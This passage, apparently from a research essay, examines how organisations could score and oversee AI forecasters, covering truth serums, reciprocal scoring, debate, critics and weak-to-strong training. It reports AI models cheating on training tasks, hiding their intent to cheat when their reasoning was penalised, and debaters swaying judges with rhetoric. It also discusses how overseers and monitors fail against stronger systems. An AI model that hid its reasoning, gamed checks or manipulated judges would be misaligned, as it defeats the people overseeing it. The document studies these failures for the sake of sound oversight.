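A well-informed minority scores better under the truth serum than under peer prediction. An AI that knows Harrisburg is the capital has an expected score of +0.42 for saying so, but only because enough other people know it too. Suppose the AI is the only one with any evidence, and 90% of the others would say yes whatever the truth was. Everyone predicts this correctly, so both answers score about zero, and the AI gains nothing by revealing what it knows. One AI among a hundred respondents also can't make its answer surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues accept that their method can't do better than the evidence people have, and suggest starting such questions with "Given current evidence".

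### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring is a simpler method designed for forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two separate groups, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully and be right on average does best by trying to do the same.

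To test this, researchers asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, for the end of the month. They randomly offered each person a prize for accuracy, a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters, or a prize drawn by lot. Seventeen superforecasters also took part and were offered a prize for accuracy.

| Group | Median error score (lower is better) |
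|---|---|
| Prize drawn by lot | −0.34 |
| Prize for matching superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Prize for accuracy | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 |

People rewarded for matching superforecasters made forecasts about as accurate as those of people rewarded for accuracy (p = 0.40). They did slightly worse on a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates (p = 0.03). This is good evidence that the method can motivate people to make an effort. But the participants were trying to match people who were better forecasters than they were, which would not be true of an AI that has overtaken the superforecasters.

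The second study, in August 2020, used the method on questions that can never resolve. Two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies, such as a mask mandate. The teams didn't communicate, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast deaths without any new policy, which did resolve. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the true figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by late September. The 2020 figure was within the range they thought plausible, so that error isn't strong evidence against them. But a forecaster who correctly expected far more deaths in 2021 would have lost money by saying so.

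For a better-informed AI, the problem follows directly from the scoring rule. If the penalty is the squared distance from the group's median, the report with the lowest expected penalty is the AI's expectation of that median:

best report = AI's own belief + error it expects the group to make.

Here the error is the group's median minus the AI's belief, so the belief cancels out. An AI that thinks an event has a 50% chance, but expects the group's median to be 5%, should report 5%. Studying the event helps the AI only by helping it predict what the group will think, so it does better to study the group.

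Karger and colleagues recognise that the method penalises private information, such as an untranslated article that one forecaster has read but others are unlikely to see. Their remedy is to use large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. This remedy works for an article but not for a conclusion that an AI reached by combining thousands of documents. If each person has a 0.1% chance of reaching the same conclusion, there is a 95% chance that nobody does.

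They also assume that forecasters care about the truth for its own sake, which would reduce the distortion but not remove it. An AI that cared equally about the truth and the prize would report 27.5% in the example, halfway between its belief and the group's forecast. After the COVID-19 study, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had always reported their true beliefs, and the other seven said they sometimes hadn't.

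### When the skilled group is wrong

Forecasts of AI progress show how badly this can go wrong. Top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026, and in September OpenAI announced an AI solution to one. The table compares a forecaster who matched the group with one who gave it a 50% chance.

| Forecast in the summer | Penalty for distance from the group's 5% | Brier score if AI solves one that year |
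|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.25 |

When an event given a 5% chance happens, that alone is weak evidence that the forecast was bad, but the group had been too cautious about AI before. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

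| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

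Reciprocal scoring against superforecasters would have rewarded the cautious answer on questions like these and penalised anyone who forecast the outcome correctly. The four results all depend on how fast AI improves, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Todd attributes the mistake partly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last.

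An organisation can't correct for this simply by raising every forecast about AI. Most forecasters rightly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated how fast AI would advance. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the scenario's quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July raised that figure to about 75%.

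### Language models as peers

Researchers have begun to use these methods on language models. In the version of peer prediction from Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a small "expert" model estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without and then with another model's answer to the same question. The second model earns

ln(probability of the first answer, given the second) − ln(probability of the first answer alone).

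The expert only has to estimate whether one answer helps to predict another, which it can do without being given the right answer. Subtracting the second term also means that an answer everyone always gives scores zero once the expert has learned to predict it.

Qiu and colleagues used these scores to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. When they instead asked a model to judge the answers directly, it did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100-fold. This is encouraging for supervising stronger models, but the tests used questions with known answers, not forecasts. The method's theory also counts a model as honest if it reports its private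 answer, even if that answer is wrong.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested the surprisingly popular method on language models. They used the models' answers to many questions to calculate how well each model's answer predicts the others', rather than asking the models to predict one another. They proved that, under their assumptions, the method has no advantage over a majority vote on average. They attribute this to the method correcting for a crowd's systematic bias, which capable models have less of than people do.

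Ai and colleagues' own methods did beat majority voting on tests of knowledge, preferences and maternal health data. One method weights each model by its estimated accuracy. On a two-choice question, a model that is right 80% of the time gets a weight of ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so a single 80% model outweighs three 60% models that disagree with it. This weighting is the best possible if the models' errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed. Ai and colleagues also extend their theory to errors that aren't independent.

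Most guarantees for these methods depend on an assumption like this. *Collective Revelation* explains that results like the truth serum's assume people's beliefs come from independent random events whose distribution everyone knows. Language models can break that assumption by sharing mistakes learned from their training data, even if raw error correlations exaggerate the overlap.

Models can score better by repeating a shared mistake than by answering honestly. Suppose two models research whether a law will pass, and both outcomes are equally likely. Each reads the evidence separately and gets the right answer 80% of the time, so their answers agree 68% of the time. Both also learned the same rumour in training, which has nothing to do with whether the law passes. The organiser scores each model by how well its answer predicts the other's, using their past record of agreement. If both answer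 honestly, each gets a log score 0.07 better than guessing. If both always repeat the rumour, their answers always agree, and each scores 0.69 better than guessing.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty remains approximately the best strategy when models have different background beliefs, provided there are many models and experts whose beliefs are drawn independently from the same population. Ten systems built on three developers' models don't meet that condition, so it is difficult for an organisation to choose peers for its best AI. If the peers are weaker forecasters, the AI scores better by hiding what only it knows. Copies of the AI know as much as it does but share its mistakes. The ideal peer is an equally good system built from different data, which may not exist.

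### Short-run stand-ins

An organisation can also score a long-range forecast by events that happen along the way. For the banana question, it could ask whether the fungus will reach a particular exporting country by the end of 2027. Suppose a forecaster gives that a 50% chance, and gives the Cavendish a 70% chance of falling below half of exports if the fungus arrives and a 26% chance if it doesn't, which makes 48% overall. The outcome in 2027 can test only the 50%, not the 70% or the 26%. An earlier event like this is therefore most useful when people agree on how it affects the final outcome but disagree about whether it will happen.

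Intermediate results can expose some errors early. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025, so it was clear more than four years before the 2030 forecast could be scored that the predicted progress towards it was too slow.

The other stand-in is a later forecast of the same event. If p is today's forecast, f is next year's forecast and y is the outcome, then

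average of (p − y)² = average of (p − f)² + average of (f − y)².

This holds if f is calibrated given everything known next year, including p. The last term doesn't depend on p, so scoring today's forecasters by their distance from f ranks them in the same order, on average, as scoring them on the outcome. Scoring against f is also much less noisy. Suppose the true chance today is 50%, and in a year it is equally likely to be 70% or 30%. One forecaster says 50% and another says 60%. The forecaster who says 50% leads by an average of 0.01 under either method. That lead reaches twice its standard error after about 64 independent questions if the organisation uses next year's forecasts, and after about 400 if it waits for the outcomes.

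Scoring today's forecasts against next year's has the same fault as reciprocal scoring if next year's forecasts are biased, because today's forecasters gain by predicting the bias. But a year of news usually removes some of the error. Scoring 2025 forecasts of AI progress against 2026 ones would have given some credit to people who expected rapid progress, though not enough, because the later forecasts were often too low as well. The later forecast should also come from someone else, because a forecaster scored against its own later forecast can get a perfect score by repeating its first one.

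Miller and colleagues analyse a similar chain, in which each person's score depends on the next person's report. They warn that the incentive to be honest can unravel from the end of the chain. The last person has no later report to be scored against and so no reason to be honest, which makes the second-last person's score unreliable, and so on back to the start. The banana question avoids this because its chain ends with an actual outcome. For a question that never resolves, Miller and colleagues suggest having the last few people report at the same time and scoring them against one another.

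Some forecasts, such as those of how an economy would have done under a different government, have no useful real-world stand-in. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to find that decision's true effect. Skill at forecasting the game may not carry over to real economies, but researchers can use it to test whether an AI distinguishes what a decision causes from what merely tends to accompany it.

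### From months to years

There is little direct evidence that skill at forecasting months ahead carries over to years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, note that long-range forecasts suffer from slow feedback and a lack of good proxies for the outcome. They argue that better methods would bring large benefits even if they improved accuracy only one to five years ahead. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, considers excellent forecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions because tournaments mostly selected them on questions that resolved within months.

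The COVID-19 study allows a small comparison because the same people forecast two horizons. Their median forecast was 26% too low for a year that had five months left, and at least 65% too low for the following year. This doesn't show that they had no skill at the longer horizon, because the following year was harder for everyone to forecast and the study had no weaker group to compare them with. In Todd's review, which does compare groups, superforecasters predicted AI progress over about 18 months less accurately than AI experts did, despite having a better record in geopolitics. But the review covers a single subject in an unusual period, so it is weak evidence about ten-year forecasts of trade or war.

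AI systems have even less of a long-range record. ForecastBench began in 2024, so its first ten-year forecasts won't resolve until 2034, and by then nobody will be using the models that made them. For now, an organisation can check how quickly its AI's advantage fades by comparing the AI's Brier score with that of a plain base-rate forecast at one, three, six and twelve months. If most of the AI's lead has disappeared by twelve months, there is little reason to expect a large lead at ten years. If the lead has barely changed, there is some reason for optimism about two or three years, but not much about ten.

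## How weaker judges could check a stronger forecaster

An organisation may want someone to read an AI's forecast and decide whether to believe it, even when the outcome is years away and the other forecasters know less than the AI. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker judges supervise work they couldn't produce or fully check themselves. Most experiments on these methods used questions with known answers, such as what happened in a short story, and some of the methods work less well when the right answer is a probability.

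### What a reader can check

After some philanthropists started a project to end respiratory infections, Astral Codex Ten asked an AI forecasting system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. The system answered 7% and cited 212 sources. Its stated reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, 50 years of vaccine research had failed, the project was at least five to seven years from selling anything, few people may bother with a regular treatment for a mild illness, and the US doesn't measure colds well enough to show that they had halved.

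A reader could check much of this in an afternoon by comparing the forecast's claims with the studies it cites and looking up how long vaccines usually take to reach the market. The reader might also notice that the last reason is about whether anyone could prove that colds had halved, rather than whether they would halve. A human superforecaster gave the same question a probability of 5% to 10%, depending on how its ambiguous wording is read.

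It is much harder to tell whether the 7% should have been 15%, although a funder would care about a doubled chance of success. Suppose the reader's own estimate is typically 10 points from the true chance, and the reader picks whichever forecast is closer to that estimate. If the true chance is 7%, the reader prefers 7% to 15% only about 66% of the time. If the choice is between 40% and 65% and one of them is right, the same reader picks the right one about 89% of the time. This kind of review can catch large errors but not small ones. Outcomes would eventually distinguish a forecaster who says 7% from one who says 15%, but only after about 160 similar questions.

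Readers also look for the wrong things. Karvetski and colleagues had people rate forecasters' rationales without seeing the probabilities. Among the top-rated two thirds of rationales, higher ratings didn't go with better forecasts. When the researchers compared all the reasoning patterns together, extreme confidence was the strongest sign of a poor forecast, but the raters gave it almost no weight. The raters also often disagreed, with an average correlation of 0.33 between pairs.

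Good sources don't guarantee a good probability either. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on questions that had already resolved, with all evidence from after the supposed forecast date hidden. Letting the systems search raised the share of correct answers from 59% to 69%. In a version where the systems also mapped out causes, correct forecasts cited more relevant sources than incorrect ones did. But the systems often found the right evidence and still failed to turn it into a well-calibrated probability. Checking every source can therefore show a reader that the forecast isn't based on invented facts, but not that the probability is right.

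### Breaking the question into parts

Splitting a forecast into probabilities that multiply together can make it easier to check. The table does this for the question about colds, using invented figures that multiply to 7% for the AI and 15% for a second forecaster.

| Sub-question | AI | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Will an effective product be on sale by 2035? | 35% | 50% |
| If so, will most people be using it by 2040? | 40% | 50% |
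| If so, will colds have halved? | 50% | 60% |
| All three | 7% | 15% |

The reader can find out where the two disagree most by putting the second forecaster's answers into the AI's forecast one at a time. Changing the answer about the product raises the AI's 7% to 10%, while changing either of the others raises it to between 8% and 9%. The afternoon is therefore best spent checking the answer about the product. Evidence on that answer will also arrive soonest, because clinical trial results will come out years before 2040.

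Splitting a question into steps can also introduce errors. The differences in the table are all 15 points or less, and a reader might accept either figure in each row, but together they double the answer. Each estimate also has to assume that the earlier steps happened. People are more likely to use a product that works well enough to be approved, so a reader who doesn't assume approval will estimate too low a figure for its use. A chain of steps also leaves out other ways the same result could happen. If cleaner indoor air had a separate 4% chance of halving colds, the AI's total would be 11%.

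There is little evidence that splitting a question into parts makes the forecast more accurate. When Chi and colleagues had systems with search also build a graph of the events that might cause the outcome, the share of correct answers fell from 69% to 64%. Karvetski and colleagues dropped numerical breakdowns from their analysis of human rationales because fewer than 1% of the rationales contained one. An organisation can still use the parts to direct a reader's attention, or multiply them together and compare the result with the AI's direct answer to check consistency.

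### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides between them. For the question about colds, one system would argue that the chance is closer to 7% and the other that it is closer to 15%. Each would present evidence, then attack the other's. The hope is that false claims are harder to defend than true ones, so that a judge who could not have found a flaw alone can recognise it once an opponent points it out.

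Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Each question had two possible answers, and software marked which of the debaters' quotations really came from the story. For comparison, judges also questioned a single AI that argued for an assigned answer, and that answer was wrong half the time.

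| What the judge had | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| One AI arguing for an assigned answer | 78% | 54% |
| A debate between two AIs | 88% | 76% |

The AI judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when the researchers made the single adviser more persuasive. This is the best evidence for debate, because an organisation has to expect future systems to be more persuasive.

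Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their result depended on verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was right. The researchers also chose questions on which every reader with unlimited time had agreed. But no passage in any document shows that colds have a 7% chance of halving, and debaters arguing for 7% and 15% could each make their case using only true statements. Debate should therefore work better on factual disputes within a forecast, such as whether any vaccine has ever worked against most cold viruses, than on the final number. Having the debaters argue for Yes and No instead of two probabilities would probably be worse, because giving both sides equal space could pull the judge towards 50%.

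### How often the judge has to be right

An organisation with two forecasts can always average them, so a judge is useful only if the judge's choices score better than the average. Suppose the forecasts differ by d and one of them is the true chance. Averaging them worsens the expected Brier score by d² ÷ 4. Choosing the wrong one worsens it by d², and choosing the right one doesn't worsen it. If r is the share of correct choices, choosing worsens the score by (1 − r)d² on average, which is less than d² ÷ 4 only if the judge is right more than 75% of the time. If the true chance lies between the two forecasts, the judge has to be even more accurate.

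Using the judge's confidence as a weight is better. If the favoured forecast gets weight r and the other gets 1 − r, the expected loss is r(1 − r)d², which is never higher than the expected loss from averaging. The table shows the losses for the manager's forecasts of 40% and 65%.

| Judge right | Cost of using the chosen forecast | Cost of weighting by confidence | Cost of averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
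| 52% | 0.0300 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| 65% | 0.0219 | 0.0142 | 0.0156 |
| 76% | 0.0150 | 0.0114 | 0.0156 |
| 88% | 0.0075 | 0.0066 | 0.0156 |

At these rates, the human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates would have been well worth using, while the AI judges would barely have improved on averaging the forecasts unless the organisation used their confidence. Weighting by confidence works only if judges can tell how reliable they are. The human judges could do this fairly well and were, if anything, underconfident. When the researchers dropped answers given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges got 94% of those right.

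Rhetoric could remove much of this advantage. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The researchers gave the trick sometimes to the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), although both sides had instructions to stick to the facts of the story. If a trick lowered a judge's accuracy by that much from 88%, the judge would be right about 79% of the time, just above the 75% needed.

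Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so an average attempt at rhetoric would probably sway judges less. But training a debater to win would also select for whatever worked on the judge.

### When the forecaster is much more capable than the judge

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had models of different strengths play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, on which

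weaker side's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400)).

If one side is 400 points better at a particular game, the weaker side has a 9% chance of winning. But a model that is 400 points better in general may have a larger or smaller advantage in that game. In the debates, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In a game about hiding malicious code, attackers gained much more from being more capable than defenders did.

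Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points, allowing for a chain of overseers in which each model checks a slightly stronger one. They estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. Debate's rate is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by guessing between two answers. If the judge were right only 52% of the time, the manager would do worse by letting the judge choose and would gain almost nothing from the judge's confidence.

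These figures come from lines fitted to models available by early 2025. The debates used questions with known answers, and the other three games were the malicious code game, the party game Mafia and a simulated AI escape, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to forecasting. The comparison between games is more useful. An organisation should look for checks that give a stronger forecaster little room to use its extra ability against the judge, such as looking up a quotation rather than judging whether an argument sounds convincing.

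### A second AI as critic

A critic is an AI that looks for mistakes in a forecast without having to defend an answer of its own. For the question about colds, the organisation could give a second system the 7% forecast and ask it to do four things:

1. Open the cited studies and report any that don't support the claim.
2. Search for routes to the outcome that the forecast left out.
3. Recalculate the probability from its parts.
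4. State how many points each objection should move the forecast, and in which direction.

The reader then checks the objections instead of all 212 sources. The critic should be able to search, because Bridgewater's supervisor model helped only when it looked up disputed facts.

A critic asked to find faults will usually find some. Suppose one forecast in ten contains a serious mistake, and the critic objects to 80% of those and 20% of the sound ones. Only 31% of its objections will concern a real mistake, so a manager who changed the forecast after every objection would do more harm than good. An organisation can measure both rates by planting errors in some forecasts, such as changing a base rate from 5% to 15%, and leaving others unchanged.

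The critic may also share the forecaster's blind spots. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI judges grade other models' answers to exam questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model from Alibaba, marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Meta model as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, graded against an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Meta model scored 51%.

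Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity starts from how often two models are right or wrong together, beyond what chance would produce. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. If they match on 91% instead, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their score is 0.5. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the models' probabilities. Across 130 models, they found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

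Measuring how often models are wrong together would be misleading for forecasts, because good forecasters all look wrong when an unlikely outcome occurs. A better test is whether a critic catches planted errors of the kinds that its own model family tends to make. A critic from another developer is a sensible default, but if the trend Goel and colleagues found continues and models' mistakes become more alike, it will give less protection as models improve.

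### Training on a weaker judge's answers

The methods so far help a judge assess one forecast at a time. Weak-to-strong training instead uses the judge's answers to train the stronger model, in the hope that the model will learn what the judge was aiming at without learning the judge's errors. For example, an analyst might give probabilities for thousands of questions that resolve after 2035, and a developer would then train a strong model on those probabilities.

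Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI by training GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. They measured success by

share of gap recovered = (trained model − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model trained on true answers − weak teacher).

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, which is closer to the judgment an organisation would want from it. Goel and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with smaller models, and their average accuracies imply that the student recovered 46% of the gap. The student gained more when its mistakes differed from the teacher's.

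A model trained to minimise the squared distance between its forecasts and a weaker judge's probabilities will learn the judge's average answer to each kind of question. If the judge is 15 points too high on some questions and 15 too low on others, with no pattern, the errors cancel and the model becomes more accurate than the judge. But if the judge puts every forecast of AI progress 20 points too low, the model learns to do the same. Burns and colleagues warn that imitation could be a bigger problem for future models, which will know human behaviour well. A strong forecaster could become very good at predicting what the judge would say.

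The reward for confidence is also risky. In Burns and colleagues' tasks, each question had a right answer, so confidence usually helped. If an event has a 65% chance of happening and training pushes the forecast to 95%, the expected Brier score worsens by 0.09.

Newer results are mixed. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers got the recovered share to 23% in a week. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better training methods and raised it to 97%. Their best method recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, but it made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. The copies also cheated. One bypassed the teacher because the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right. A forecasting version might similarly learn to copy the market price. Anthropic hopes that a general solution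 would extend to problems that nobody can grade by their outcome, which would include ten-year forecasts.

An organisation can train on outcomes for questions that resolve within months, so it needs weak-to-strong training only for distant questions, which differ from any it can test on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that when the test material differed from the training material, simply training a strong model on its weak teachers' labels often left it worse than those teachers. Their method instead learns how much to rely on each of several teachers. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small set of questions with known answers to learn which of a teacher's labels are reliable, then trains only on those. For forecasts, the known answers could come from resolved questions, but a judge who is reliable about next month may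 not be reliable about 2040.

### Whether the reasoning produced the number

Readers, critics and debate judges rely on written reasoning, but the reasoning a model writes down may not be what led to its forecast. The AI might have reached 7% because similar questions in its training data had low answers, and then written a plausible account of viruses and vaccine trials.

Without waiting for the outcome, an organisation can test whether an AI's forecast depends on the reasons given for it. If the stated reasoning for a 7% forecast relies on a 35% chance of an effective product, the organisation can rerun the question with an invented trial result that should raise that chance to 70%. If nothing else changes, the forecast should double to 14%. If it stays at 7%, it didn't depend on the stated reason. A similar test is to remove a source that the AI identified as decisive. Both tests show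 whether the forecast responds to the stated reason, but not whether it changes by the right amount.

Grading what a model writes can make its reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning showed that it meant to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. The researchers recommend against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

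A forecasting company could easily cause the same problem. If it penalised a model for writing that it had copied the market price, the model might go on copying and stop saying so. If it rewarded the use of base rates, the model might add one to every explanation after settling on a number. Developers should train models on the accuracy of their forecasts and leave the reasoning ungraded, so that readers can still learn something from it. Organisations that buy forecasts can ask the developer whether training rewarded the explanations.

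### A test on questions that resolve within weeks

An organisation or a research group could test these methods on real forecasts. It would collect questions that resolve within two to six weeks, get forecasts from two strong AI systems, and keep the questions on which they differ by at least 20 points. Human judges would have ten minutes per question and no access to search. For each question, different judges would see:

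- the two forecasts alone;
- the forecasts and the written reasoning;
- the forecasts split into sub-questions;
- the forecasts with a critic's objections;
- a debate between the two systems.

Each judge would first write down their own forecast, so that researchers could separate what the method added from what the judge already knew. The judge would then estimate the probability that each AI forecast was the better one, and the researchers would use those probabilities as weights. They would measure each method by how much the weighted forecast improved the Brier score over a plain average.

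The number of questions needed depends on how often judges pick the better forecast. Suppose the forecasts differ by 25 percentage points, one of them is the true chance, and judges pick it 65% of the time from the written reasoning and 88% of the time after a debate. Detecting that difference in accuracy would take about 1,500 questions, after correcting for comparing three methods with the written reasoning. With five groups of judges, this comes to 1,250 hours of reading. Khan and colleagues' judges spent over a thousand. If debate raised accuracy only to 75%, the experiment would need about 7,000 questions. Scoring the judges against a later market price instead of the outcome would reduce the number of questions needed.

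Finding enough suitable questions may be harder than paying the judges. If two systems' forecasts typically differ by 14 points, they will be at least 20 points apart on only about 15% of questions, so the systems would have to answer around 10,000 questions to produce 1,500 with a gap that large. Choosing each pair of forecasts from ten systems would require far fewer questions, but more of the forecasts would be obviously wrong.

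Weak-to-strong training needs a separate test. Researchers could train a model on the judges' forecasts for an early batch of questions without showing it the outcomes. They would then compare its forecasts on a later batch with those of the judges and of a copy trained on the true outcomes. To imitate the problem of questions that resolve far in the future, the early batch should resolve within two weeks and the later one after several months.

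A method works if its Brier score is lower than those of both the plain average and the forecasts weighted by judges who read only the written reasoning, with 95% intervals for both differences that exclude zero. If judges become more confident but the score doesn't improve, the method has failed, even if they say it helped. The researchers should also repeat the test with AI judges of several strengths. If the gain disappears as the judges get weaker, the method would still be useful today, but there would be no reason to trust it with forecasters far better than people. On some questions, the researchers should also secretly tell one debater or critic to defend a slanted forecast as persuasively as it can. If the gain disappears on those questions, the organisation can use the method to catch honest mistakes, but not to check an AI that may have a reason to mislead it.
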